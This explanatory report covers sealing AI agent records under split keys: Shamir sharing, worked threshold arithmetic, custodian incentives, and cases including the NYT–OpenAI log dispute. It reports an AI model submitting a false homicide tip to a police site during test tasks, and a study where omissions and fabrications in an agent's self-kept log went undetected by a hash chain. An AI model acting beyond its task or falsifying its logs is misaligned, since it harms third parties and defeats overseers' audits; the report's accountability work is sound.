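# Who should hold the key shares to sealed AI agent records, and how many must agree to open them

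## How a split key seals and opens an agent record

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that acts on someone's behalf by placing orders, sending messages, editing databases and handing work to other agents. The company or person that runs the agent, its operator, usually keeps an agent record, which stores the agent's instructions, its actions and the replies it received. When the agent's dealings with someone go wrong, that record is often the best evidence of what happened, but it also contains a lot that neither side wants a stranger to read.

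A sealed record is an agent record that stays encrypted until an agreed condition, such as a dispute, allows it to be opened. One way to seal a record is to encrypt it and divide the decryption key among several holders. Each holder is a custodian, each part of the key is a share, and the custodians of one key are its panel. The threshold is the number of custodians who must cooperate before anyone can read the record. On a 2-of-3 panel, any two of the three custodians can open it, and in general any t of n can. Cryptographers have known how to split a key this way since 1979. Choosing the custodians and the threshold is mostly an institutional question, but the arithmetic narrows the options.

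### A disputed order

Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent haggles by message with a supplier's sales agent, then places an order. A week later, 12,000 pump seals arrive. The manufacturer insists that its agent ordered 1,200. The supplier, which is the counterparty (the party dealing with the agent), insists that the agent ordered 12,000.

The purchasing agent's record could settle the matter. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose a logging design that stores eight things about every action: what the model proposed to do, which automatic checks ran and with what verdict, which human approved it, the exact call that went out, what came back, which sources the agent had consulted, which versions of the code were running, and who delegated the task with what authority. If the proposal reads 1,200 and the outgoing call reads 12,000, the manufacturer's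 own software garbled the order. If both read 1,200, suspicion moves to the supplier. (The design deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because it can expose private data and intellectual property and because some model providers may forbid logging it.)

The same record also contains the manufacturer's ceiling price, the quotes from rival suppliers and the name of the employee who approved the purchase. Publishing it would settle the question of quantity but give the supplier a large advantage in the next negotiation. Where a record does include reasoning, *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) warns that open audit also lets competitors train a copy of the model on the traces and gives attackers more chances to extract sensitive training data. Publication is also hard to reverse. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (Oswal, 2026) points out that engineers build audit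 ledgers to resist deletion and keep them for years, so a payment memo that enters one stays there.

Encrypting the record and leaving the key with the manufacturer solves the privacy problem, but the manufacturer could then refuse to open the record, open only the entries that help its case, or lose the key. Oswal objects to plain encryption because the contents remain readable to whoever holds the key, which for an audit ledger is the party under audit. Giving the whole key to one outsider would still leave the record dependent on a single party. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, describe any single party with access to a key as a point of failure for confidentiality, integrity and availability.

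### Sealing

With a panel in place, sealing the purchasing agent's record takes four steps.

1. The custodians generate a key pair. Anyone may use the public key to lock something. The matching private key exists only as shares.
2. After a dealing, the logging software draws a fresh random key and encrypts the record with it, using an ordinary cipher.
3. The software locks that fresh key with the panel's public key, stores the locked key beside the encrypted record, and erases the unlocked one.
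4. It also stores a hash of the original record, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, so that whoever later opens the record can check that it is the one the software sealed.

With two layers of encryption, the custodians handle only the locked key, a short string, so they can open a record for an arbitrator without reading it themselves. Since every record has its own fresh key, opening the pump-seal order exposes no other order. The software can also bind a readable label to the locked key, with the order number, the parties and the date, so that a custodian can compare it with the arbitrator's request before helping.

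If the manufacturer's own software writes the record, the manufacturer handles the contents before encryption and can keep a copy. Sealing hides the contents from the operator only if someone else writes the record. Even when the manufacturer writes it, sealing still protects the supplier against the record disappearing or being changed, and protects the manufacturer against the supplier browsing it. Someone also has to store the encrypted file, because the custodians can't recover the record from their key shares if the file is lost.

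### A 2-of-3 split by hand

Using several locks to require several keyholders quickly becomes impractical. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. Each of the 462 possible groups of five must lack the key to a different lock, so the cabinet needs 462 locks and each scientist carries 252 keys.

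Shamir's scheme uses a curve instead of locks. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general t points determine a polynomial of degree t − 1. The scheme hides the secret where the curve crosses the vertical axis and gives each custodian one other point on the curve.

A 2-of-3 split needs only a line. If the secret is 7 and the randomly chosen slope is 5, the line is f(x) = 7 + 5x. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, so the numbers return to 0 after 16. Custodian 1 gets f(1) = 12, custodian 2 gets f(2) = 17, which becomes 0, and custodian 3 gets f(3) = 22, which becomes 5.

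Custodians 1 and 2 can recover the secret from their shares. From x = 1 to x = 2, the value changes from 12 to 0, so the slope is −12, which is 5 modulo 17. Subtracting the slope from the value at x = 1 gives the secret at x = 0, which is 12 − 5 = 7. Equivalently, they can double custodian 1's share and subtract custodian 2's, which gives 24 − 0 = 24, or 7 modulo 17. The other two pairs can also recover the secret, using slightly different formulas.

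A single share, by contrast, gives nothing away. Custodian 1 knows that the line passes through 12 at x = 1, but for every candidate secret from 0 to 16 exactly one line does that:

| Candidate secret | Slope that fits | Share of custodian 1 | Share of custodian 2 | Share of custodian 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 4 | 13 |
| 7 (the real one) | 5 | 12 | 0 | 5 |
| 16 | 13 | 12 | 8 | 4 |

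The remaining thirteen candidates fit too. Because the slope was random, all seventeen are equally likely, and custodian 1 is no better off than someone with no share. No amount of computing power changes this. Shamir proved in general that every possible secret remains equally likely to someone who holds t − 1 shares. A real key has far more than seventeen possible values, but the same argument applies.

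### Generating the shares jointly

The person who chose the 7 in that example is called the dealer. A dealer who keeps a copy of the secret can open every record without consulting the panel. *Thetacrypt* (2025), which describes a software service for threshold cryptography, lists two ways to set up a panel: trust a dealer, or have the custodians run a joint key generation protocol.

*A Voting-Based Blockchain Interoperability Oracle* (2021) gives a plain account of the first such protocol, by Torben Pedersen. Every custodian acts as dealer for a random secret of their own, and each then adds up the shares received. Suppose the three custodians draw the lines 3 + x, 10 + 6x and 11 + 15x, again modulo 17:

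| Line | Sent to custodian 1 | Sent to custodian 2 | Sent to custodian 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + x, drawn by custodian 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 10 + 6x, drawn by custodian 2 | 16 | 5 | 11 |
| 11 + 15x, drawn by custodian 3 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Sum modulo 17 | 12 | 0 | 5 |

The sums are the familiar shares 12, 0 and 5. The three lines add up to 7 + 5x, so the joint secret is 7, which nobody picked or has seen. Each custodian knows one part of the secret (3, 10 or 11) and their own sum.

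The panel still needs a public key, and custodians need a way to catch a colleague who sends out inconsistent values. Putting the numbers into exponents provides both. The powers of 8 modulo 103 repeat after exactly seventeen steps, so they suit this example. Custodian 1 publishes 8³ = 100 and 8¹ = 8, which commit to the line 3 + x. Custodian 2, who received the value 5, checks that 8⁵ equals 100 × 8 × 8. Both equal 14, so the value is genuine. The custodians multiply the three published constants, 8³ × 8¹⁰ × 8¹¹, to get the panel's public key, 72, which is 8⁷, without learning the 7. Anyone could find the exponent by trial with numbers this small, but real systems use numbers so large that no practical method on ordinary computers recovers the exponent from the power.

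### Threshold decryption

When the arbitrator asks for the pump-seal record, the custodians could pool their shares and rebuild the private key. Shamir suggested something similar for company cheques, where a device would read three executives' cards, form a temporary copy of the signing key, and destroy it afterwards. This is a poor choice for sealed records because whoever holds the rebuilt key, even for a second, can open every record the panel has sealed.

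Threshold decryption avoids the problem. Each custodian contributes a partial result, and the whole key never comes together in one place. To seal the record, the logging software picked a random number, say 3. It stored 8³ = 100 next to the record and used 72³ = 79 to lock the record's fresh key. Unlocking means getting 79 back, and 79 happens to be 100⁷. So:

- Custodian 1 raises 100 to the power of their share: 100¹² = 64.
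- Custodian 2 does likewise: 100⁰ = 1.
- The arbitrator combines the two. "Twice the first share minus the second" becomes, in exponents, "square the first result and divide by the second": 64² ÷ 1 = 79 modulo 103.

The arbitrator now has 79, the number that unlocks this record, and uses it to decrypt the record and compare its hash with the stored one. The next record was sealed with a different random number, so 79 does not open it. Each opening needs a new decision by at least t custodians, which is the main reason for having a panel.

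The mathematics is old, but it has no official standards yet. NIST, the US standards agency, issued its call for threshold schemes in January 2026, and by October research teams had presented 60 previews across three rounds, with full submissions still to come. Most of the previews concern digital signatures, and seven list public-key encryption, the category that covers threshold decryption. An operator who wants a panel today has to choose among research and commercial implementations. The operator should also consider how long its records must stay secret, because the older public-key methods that NIST has standardized are vulnerable to quantum computers, according to Brandão and Peralta.

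### Improper opening and lock-out

A panel can fail in two opposite ways. An improper opening happens when someone reads a record without authority because at least t shares were misused, stolen or compelled. A lock-out happens when nobody can open a record that ought to be opened, because at least n − t + 1 of the n shares are missing and fewer than t remain. A custodian who refuses to cooperate has the same effect as one whose share was destroyed.

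For five custodians the choices look like this:

| Threshold | Misused shares that cause an improper opening | Missing shares that cause a lock-out |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2-of-5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 |

The two numbers in each row add up to six, and for any panel they add up to n + 1. Raising the threshold by one therefore means that an improper opening takes one more share and a lock-out takes one fewer. Only a larger panel can improve both. Shamir singled out the balanced case, n = 2t − 1, such as 2-of-3 or 3-of-5. On a 3-of-5 panel, if two shares are destroyed and a thief gets two of the other three, the owner can still recover the key but the thief cannot. These counts don't measure how likely either failure is, which depends on who the custodians are.

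A thief can also collect shares over time. One share stolen this year and another in three years are enough to open a record sealed for a 2-of-3 panel. Shamir's remedy is to replace the shares now and then with new shares of the same secret, by changing the slope and keeping the 7. With 7 + 9x, the shares become 16, 8 and 0. A thief who combines custodian 1's old share (12) with custodian 2's new share (8) computes 24 − 8 = 16 instead of 7. The remedy works only if the custodians destroy their old shares.

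Writers on split keys use the letter t in two ways. In this report, it is the smallest number of custodians who can open a record together. *Thetacrypt* uses it for the largest number who can combine their shares and still learn nothing, so opening a record takes at least t + 1. "Threshold 2" in a product description could therefore mean that two custodians are needed or three, and a buyer should ask which.

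### Where agent systems keep the key

Almost none of this has been applied to agent records. Laws increasingly require such records to exist. Article 12 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires that high-risk AI systems be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. But a duty to log doesn't determine who may read the log, and most of the engineering so far has focused on tamper-evidence, which is different from sealing. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so a later edit breaks the chain of hashes.

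Agent Flight Recorder illustrates the difference. In tests on synthetic workloads, it caught every edit, deletion, reordering and forked history, with no false alarms, and took about 48 microseconds per event. It can also encrypt the contents, but the operator derives all the keys from one master secret and gives an auditor the keys to particular events. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that this gives selective disclosure only when the operator cooperates; an auditor who obtains the key to a whole batch of events can read everything in it. This amounts to a 1-of-1 panel whose only custodian, the operator, is a party to the dispute. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a service that authorizes agents' actions from outside the agent's own machine, also chains its log entries and encrypts their contents. Once the retention period ends, the service erases the encrypted contents and keeps the chain. If a dispute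 started after that, the parties could prove that an order went out but could not read the quantity.

Tamper-evidence does not show that a log is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's software keeps about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none, since an entry that was never written does not break the chain. A log kept outside the agent's software flagged all 28. Sealed records have the same weakness. If the manufacturer's software never logged the outgoing call, an honest panel will open a record that lacks it.

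In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) therefore has the service that receives an agent's call write the record. The service signs a receipt, encrypts it to the agent's owner and publishes it in a public log, which takes a median of about half a millisecond of computing per call. The operator can no longer forge the trail. In the pump-seal case, however, the receiving service belongs to the supplier, so the receipt comes from the opposing party, and Figuera concedes that the design cannot detect a single service that colludes with the operator. The receipt also contains only hashes of the input and output, so someone must still produce the order itself. A single party, the owner, again holds the key. If the owner loses it, every past receipt becomes unreadable, and Figuera leaves key escrow (a spare key with a third party) out of the first version. As of May 2026, no service had adopted the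 protocol.

TRUST comes closest of these proposals to a panel. Huang and colleagues break an agent's work into small pieces and encrypt each under its own key. An auditor receives the keys to the assigned piece and the pieces immediately before it, and a k-of-n scheme controls how the keys are distributed. They state that colluding auditors cannot reconstruct a whole workflow if they make up less than a third of all auditors. TRUST does split access, but for a different purpose. Its auditors routinely read their pieces to grade the work, whereas custodians of a sealed record should read nothing and act rarely. The description of the privacy layer also does not specify k, the number that matters most here.

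Oswal prefers a design without a key, in which software on the customer's side strips identifying fields before anything reaches the ledger, and the ledger stores a hash of the complete original. An auditor who later receives the original can confirm that it matches the hash. Eight of the 19 fields in Oswal's reference set never leave the customer's side in raw form. This is better than sealing for data that will never matter in a dispute, because no one outside the customer holds the raw fields to leak. In the pump seal case, it helps only if the manufacturer kept the original order and is willing to produce it.

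## Deciding whether the operator and its counterparties should hold shares

The operator and the counterparty are the obvious first candidates for custodian because they already know about the dealing and nobody has to pay them to take part. But they will also be the ones fighting over the record. If pump seals cost $5 each, the record in the pump-seal dispute will determine who bears $54,000 for the 10,800 seals that the manufacturer says it never ordered. Both companies had reason to want a readable record when they set up the panel, but one of them probably no longer does once the seals arrive.

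| | While the dealing goes well | Once the parties disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer opens the record | Gains little, since its own software wrote the record and may have kept a copy | Wins if the record shows that 1,200 went out |
| Manufacturer keeps it shut | Hides its ceiling price and the rival quotes from the supplier | Also hides a garbled order, if there was one |
| Manufacturer loses its share | Saves the trouble of guarding it | Gets the effect of a refusal, with a better excuse |
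| Supplier opens the record | Learns the ceiling price and the rival quotes | Also wins if 12,000 went out |
| Supplier keeps it shut | Gains little | Avoids losing if 1,200 went out |
| Supplier loses its share | Saves the trouble of guarding it | Gets the effect of a refusal, with a better excuse |

Before a dispute, the main risk is that a curious supplier will try to read the records. Once a dispute begins, the main risk is that the company that expects to lose won't respond when asked for its share, and both companies often have a fair idea which one that is. That company can plausibly claim to have lost its share, because people do lose things they haven't needed for three years.

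### Opening alone, blocking and contributing

The power a share gives a party depends on the threshold. If opening a record takes t of n shares, a party and its allies can open it alone with t shares and block every opening with n − t + 1. With fewer shares than either number, they need other holders to join them. A custodian with one share can open alone on a 1-of-3 panel, block on a 3-of-3 panel, and do neither on a 2-of-3 panel.

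An n-of-n rule, under which the records can be read only if every shareholder agrees, gives the likely loser of a dispute a veto, even though it sounds fair to both sides. The manufacturer has a $54,000 incentive to refuse if its software garbled the order, and the supplier has the same incentive if it didn't. Adding honest arbiters doesn't help if the rule still requires every share.

A party with a veto can also demand payment for its consent. Goharshady (2021), in *Irrationality, Extortion, or Trusted Third-parties*, argues that a buyer and a seller of physical goods cannot trade securely over a blockchain without a trusted third party. Sealed records aren't physical goods, but a 2-of-2 panel has a similar weakness, because the company that minds a deadlock less can charge the other to end it.

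Low thresholds create a different problem, because holders with a shared interest can open the record together. Suppose two suppliers bid for the pump-seal order, and the panel consists of the manufacturer and both bidders, with a threshold of two. The bidders can open the record and read the manufacturer's ceiling price. Neither has to bribe the other, because both want to know it. Raising the threshold to three stops them but gives each company a veto. A panel of only these three companies will have one of these problems at any threshold.

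### The 2-of-3 panel with an arbiter

The usual solution is to add someone with no stake in the order. *Escrow protocols for cryptocurrencies* (Goldfeder, Bonneau and colleagues, 2017) analyzes this arrangement for people who buy physical goods with Bitcoin. The buyer sends the payment to an address for which the buyer, the seller and a mediator each hold one key, and any two of them can release the money. If the goods arrive, the buyer and the seller release it without the mediator. If they disagree, the mediator looks at evidence such as tracking numbers and signs with the side it believes.

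On a 2-of-3 panel for the pump-seal record, the manufacturer, the supplier and an arbiter would hold one share each. The two companies could open the record together and settle without paying anyone. The arbiter would have to act only if one of them refused. At that point one company is offering its share and the other is withholding it, so the arbiter decides alone. Once a dispute begins, the 2-of-3 panel works like a 1-of-1 panel whose only member is the arbiter. (A later section puts numbers on the risks of this panel.)

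Goldfeder and colleagues accept this limit. They call a scheme secure if the mediator cannot take the money without help from the buyer or the seller. They explain that no scheme can guarantee more, because a mediator who can enforce an honest ruling over the loser's objection can also enforce a corrupt one. For example, a seller who secretly controls the mediator can invent a dispute and win it.

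The arbiter need not learn anything until there is a dispute. In one version of the Bitcoin scheme, the buyer and seller disguise the mediator's key so that the mediator can't tell they have named it. In a version with a jointly generated key, which is closer to a sealed-record panel, all three must take part in the setup, but they can reuse the key for later deals with each other. When the arbiter acts on a sealed record, it can see from the label who is in dispute and over which order. It has to read the record only if it is also judging the case, which is a good reason to have someone else judge.

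Either side can bribe the arbiter. A supplier who wants to learn the ceiling price can pay the arbiter to help open the records when there is no real dispute, and a manufacturer with a garbled order can pay it to refuse. The arbiter can also extort money by doing nothing until somebody pays. Goldfeder and colleagues note that a mediator who loses nothing from an unresolved dispute risks its reputation but no money by trying this. They propose that the mediator post a bond equal to the buyer's payment and get it back only when the dispute ends. The mediator then has to take part in every deal, disputed or not, and tie up its own money each time.

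They also propose a group of mediators. The buyer and seller each pick the same number, then together pick one more as a tie-breaker. The money moves if the buyer and seller agree, or if one of them has a majority of the mediators on its side. With three mediators, a corrupt seller must win over two instead of one, and extortion by delay also takes two. Even all three mediators together cannot take the money, because moving it always requires the buyer or the seller.

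The gain is smaller than it looks if each side picks someone loyal to it, because their votes cancel out and the tie-breaker again decides alone. A group protects the parties only to the extent that the people each side picks will vote against that side.

### Releasing information instead of money

A second payment can correct a wrong payment, but a wrong decision to open a record can't be undone, because the supplier's sales team can't forget a ceiling price they have seen. A wrong refusal can be reversed while enough shares survive. An arbiter in doubt should therefore keep the record shut, make sure nobody destroys a share, and contribute its own share only after the losing side has had time to appeal.

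The cryptography also differs. In the Bitcoin scheme, a party signs a transaction that names the recipient, so a mediator who receives the signature can't redirect the money. A partial decryption isn't tied to a recipient, so an arbiter who receives the supplier's partial decryption can add its own and read the record. Custodians should therefore encrypt their partial decryptions and send them directly to the person entitled to read the record.

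Theft of money is also easier to notice than an unauthorized opening, which leaves the encrypted file unchanged. The manufacturer may never find out that someone opened it.

The bond doesn't work well for sealed records either. An escrowed payment has to go to somebody, so a mediator who releases nothing has plainly failed, whereas an arbiter can be right to refuse to open a record. A bond could still force the arbiter to issue a signed decision by a deadline, but a bribed refusal would meet that requirement as well as an honest one. A record also has no obvious price from which to set the amount of the bond.

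Finally, the buyer and seller may do as they like with their own money, but the pump-seal record also contains other people's data: rival suppliers' quotes and an employee's name. If the manufacturer kept no readable copy, a 2-of-3 panel lets the manufacturer and supplier agree to read all of it, with no one to object on behalf of the people concerned. If the manufacturer did keep a copy, no panel can stop it from passing the quotes on. The logging software can reduce the harm by sealing other people's data under a separate key that the two companies can't use by themselves.

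### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

Most AI systems have no panel, and the operator holds the logs outright. Such logs are the subject of a long dispute in the copyright suit The New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The plaintiffs, who now include other news organizations, want ChatGPT conversations that could show how the system used their articles. The logs might help OpenAI too. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* cites a Reuters report that the judge also considered them relevant to OpenAI's claim that the Times manipulated evidence.

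According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the Times asked the court to make OpenAI keep every conversation indefinitely, including those users had deleted, and in May 2025 it demanded 1.4 billion of them. OpenAI says it resisted both demands. The dispute then narrowed to 20 million conversations. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), these were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excluded business and education customers.

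Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the sample on November 7, 2025. She refused to reconsider in December because OpenAI had not shown that users' privacy was at risk once it had de-identified the logs and a protective order covered them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). Wang rejected OpenAI's offer to search the logs itself and pick out the conversations that involved the plaintiffs, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI says it complied. In March, Wang ordered it to produce 88 million more logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, and postponed deciding on a request for sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid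 for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

On July 9, 2026, the news organizations filed another motion for sanctions. They accused OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its logs and training data, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*. OpenAI also accuses the Times of secretly deleting evidence of the newspaper's own use of OpenAI's models. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion as of early December 2026.

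The July allegations remain unproven, and disclosing the private chats of millions of strangers raises a privacy objection that disclosing a purchase order doesn't. The offer to search is the part most relevant to sealed records. An operator would want to choose which logs the other side sees whether it had something to hide or sincerely wanted to protect its users, and an outsider would struggle to tell which. A panel could avoid having to judge the operator's motives by opening the logs to a neutral searcher.

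### A record that nobody knew to ask for

A party that holds a key share can refuse to open a record only if somebody asks it to. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was a Philadelphia police site that collects tips on unsolved murders. The model filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the site's records, where it had ended up as spam and had not been forwarded to them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* dates Anthropic's call to October 7, 81 days after the tip.

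A share would have been useless to the police during those 81 days, because they didn't know that they had dealt with an agent. Anthropic came forward on its own, and there is no sign that it withheld the log. Still, disclosure depended on the operator finding the incident and deciding to report it. Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which leaves the affected organizations unnamed and gives less detail than usual about each case. Anthropic gives good reasons for this, citing the organizations' requests and the risk of exposing weaknesses in their systems, but the operator was still choosing what to disclose.

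*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes a way to make evidence less dependent on the operator. The paper is an individual draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, and it expired in October. The operator signs a numbered record of every action with significant outside effects and submits it to an independent "evidence custodian" within 300 seconds of capture. The custodian must have no financial or operational interest in the agent's behavior, and it can add records but not change or delete them. A regulator, insurer or counterparty can then verify a record without the operator's help, and a gap in the numbering shows that a record is missing.

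The Philadelphia police could have used such a record if the tip had carried a pointer to it. They would have learned little from it, because the mandatory fields hold hashes of the agent's input and output, and readable summaries are optional. In the pump-seal dispute, the manufacturer could no longer deny that its agent had placed an order, but it could still withhold the quantity. As with a hash chain, an action that the operator's software never logged leaves no gap in the records. Emirdag concedes that an operator and a custodian who collude can invent or suppress records, and that no one who relies on that custodian alone would notice.

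### Whether courts can make refusal unprofitable

Lawyers may reply that a veto over evidence is of little use in front of a judge. If the manufacturer withholds its share, the judge can assume that the figure in the record is 12,000 (an adverse inference), and can also fine the manufacturer or order it to pay the other side's legal fees.

Whether this works depends on how likely it is. Suppose the manufacturer knows that the record would lose it the case, and that without the record it wins unless the judge draws the inference. Opening the record costs $54,000. If the judge draws the inference with probability q and adds a penalty S, withholding costs q × (54,000 + S) on average. With no added penalty, withholding is cheaper whenever the inference is less than certain. To remove the advantage, S has to reach 54,000 × (1 − q)/q:

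| Chance of the inference | Penalty needed on top of losing the case |
|---|---|
| 75% | $18,000 |
| 50% | $54,000 |
| 25% | $162,000 |

A court is less likely to penalize a party that loses its share than one that refuses to use it. Under Rule 37 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can treat disputed facts as established against a party that disobeys an order to produce evidence. When a party has lost electronic evidence, the judge may presume that it was unfavorable only after finding that the party meant to deprive the other side of it. It is unclear how a court would apply this to a lost key share, but a custodian who wants the record to stay shut has an incentive to lose its share rather than refuse to use it. Regular drills would make a deliberate loss harder to pass off as an accident. If every custodian has to help open a dummy record each quarter, one whose share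 worked in June would struggle to explain losing it in July, a week after the complaint.

Seeking sanctions also takes time and money. O'Brien and Noveck (2026), in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, report that the sanctions the Times wants include attorney fees for the work of getting evidence it says OpenAI improperly withheld. They also report that the Times had spent more than $28 million on its court fights with AI companies, and no one will spend that much on a dispute over pump seals.

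A contract can do better than a court here, because the purchase terms could make a company lose on the disputed quantity if its share is missing ten days after a valid request, whatever the reason. That brings q close to 1 without any inquiry into motives, though it is harsh on a company that lost its share honestly. Such penalties are worth having, but they don't make a veto safe. They fail when the record contains something worse than the dispute. A manufacturer whose record revealed a price-fixing arrangement, for example, would gladly pay $54,000 to keep it shut. An outsider who needs to know what the agent did, such as a regulator or an injured stranger, also gets nothing from a rule that only settles the dispute between the two companies.

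### How many shares the parties may hold

If opening a record takes t of the n shares, each party, together with its affiliates and anyone it pays, should hold at most t − 1 shares, so that they can't open the record alone, and at most n − t, so that they can't block others from opening it.

If the record contains other people's data, or if an outsider might need it, the same two limits should apply to both sides' combined shares. The companies then can't open the record without a neutral custodian, and can't keep it shut by both refusing.

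Here is what the rule means when the operator and the counterparty hold one share each:

| Panel | Can one side block? | Can both sides open it without a neutral? | Can the neutrals open it if both sides refuse? | Neutrals needed when only one side agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2, no neutrals | Yes | Yes | No | Not possible |
| 2-of-3, one neutral | No | Yes | No | The only one |
| 3-of-5, three neutrals | No | No | Yes, if all three agree | Two of three |
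| 4-of-7, five neutrals | No | No | Yes, if four agree | Three of five |

A 2-of-3 panel is enough for a modest deal whose record concerns only the two companies, if both trust the arbiter. When a record also concerns other people, 3-of-5 is the smallest panel in the table that meets both limits. A 4-of-7 panel can still open the record if both companies refuse and one neutral custodian has disappeared.

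Sometimes neither the operator nor its counterparties should hold shares. The Philadelphia police never agreed to deal with an agent and could hardly have joined a panel beforehand, and an agent with thousands of counterparties can't give each of them a share of one key. If the operator still held a share in such cases, no one on the panel would represent the other side. Neutral custodians should then hold every share, and they should have to notify the people affected and hear their objections before opening the records.

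Under the formula of Goldfeder and colleagues, mediators can never act without the buyer or the seller. The larger panels lack this protection, so three neutral custodians on a 3-of-5 panel can collude to read a record that neither company wanted opened.

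## Choosing among courts, regulators and independent trustees

The three neutral custodians on a 3-of-5 panel can collude to open the records, so the manufacturer and the supplier need to vet each one before handing out shares. They need to know whether the custodian wants to see what is in the records, whether it can keep its share secret and answer a request within days, and whether a government can put pressure on it. They also need to know who appoints it, pays it and can dismiss it. Finally, they need to know whether it will still have the share when a dispute comes, since in most US states a buyer or seller has four years to sue over a sale of goods.

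### Courts

Courts look like the natural choice. A US district judge has no stake in an order for pump seals, serves for life, and has a salary that Congress cannot cut. The courts will almost certainly outlive both companies, and they have long experience keeping trade secrets and informants' names under seal.

Courts have a poor recent record of keeping sealed documents secret. In August 2025, the federal judiciary acknowledged "recent escalated cyberattacks" on its electronic filing system in U.S. Courts' *Cybersecurity Measures Strengthened in Light of Attacks on Judiciary's Case Management System* (2025). A week later, Bloomberg Government's *Russian Hackers Lurked in US Courts for Years, Took Sealed Files* (2025) described a report on the breach. The hackers had used stolen credentials and a weakness in an outdated server to get in, had access for several years, and searched specifically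 for sealed records. The attribution to Russia comes from two unnamed people. The hackers targeted trial courts in at least three federal judicial circuits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Foreign Hackers Said to Access Sealed National Security Cases* (2025). The courts had said only that May that they were starting to introduce multifactor authentication, a basic safeguard.

Some courts went back to paper, and by late September more than 20 had blocked electronic viewing of sealed documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack* (2025). The long-term fix is a new filing system, which the judiciary has brought forward by two to three years. Bloomberg Government's *US Courts Speed Up Plans for New Case System After Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that six district courts will test parts of it this year. The upgrade could cost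 $800 million, and the judiciary is raising its fees for online court records to help pay for it, according to Law360's *PACER Fees Will Rise To Fund Cyber Defense Upgrades*. A company that gave a court a key share would have no say in how the court restricts access to sealed documents, or in the new system's schedule and funding.

A split key would have limited the damage. The hackers could read whatever they found in the filing system, but a court serving as custodian would hold only one share and could keep it on a device not connected to that system. A long intrusion would still be a threat, because an intruder who stays for years can collect shares one by one unless the custodians replace them regularly.

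Courts also depend on contractors. BAE Systems, a defense company, runs the center that sends out notices for every federal bankruptcy court (U.S. Courts, *Cybersecurity Incident Disrupting Bankruptcy Court Operations*, 2026). The notices stopped on October 9, 2026, after a cyberattack on BAE (Otto, *Cybersecurity incident at BAE Systems disrupts US bankruptcy court system*, 2026). Service was only beginning to resume on October 26, and officials had meanwhile declared an emergency that let judges extend deadlines (Greig, *Federal bankruptcy courts contractor says no data stolen during cyber intrusion*, 2026). Extending deadlines is a reasonable way for a court to cope with an outage, but an arbitrator who needed the court's key share that month would have had to wait.

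#### Shares for twelve appeals courts

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that gives courts shares of statistics rather than of keys. US judges issue secret orders that make technology companies hand over users' data, and outsiders don't know how many. The system would publish totals for these orders without revealing any one judge's figures.

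Suppose a judge has issued 14 orders for Google data. The judge splits that number into twelve shares and sends one to each of the twelve regional appeals courts. In the simplest version, eleven shares are random numbers and the twelfth is chosen so that all twelve add up to 14. Each court adds up the shares it has received from all the judges, and the twelve results add up to the national total. Each judge's figure stays secret as long as at least one court keeps its shares secret.

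In tests, computing a total across 1,000 judges took less than 20 seconds once the shares had arrived. When 300 judges computed the total directly with one another, it took nearly eight minutes. Harder questions, such as how many judges had issued more than ten orders, took tens of minutes for large groups. Frankle and colleagues simulated all the courts on one computer with random data, so these times exclude real network delays. In August 2018, MIT News reported that they were still looking for judges to help build a prototype.

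A court's servers can clearly handle the arithmetic, but the twelve-court rule would be bad for sealed records because it needs every share. When an appeals court loses its share of a statistic, the judges can send new shares because they still have their own figures. But if the court lost its share of a decryption key, no record sealed under that key could be opened.

The design also assumes that courts follow the procedure, though the paper gives reasons for caution. It does not assume that court staff can be trusted with other courts' secrets, and it cites Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith's observation that courts often forget to unseal orders after the seals expire. Even a court that lasts for centuries may lose track of a key share within ten years.

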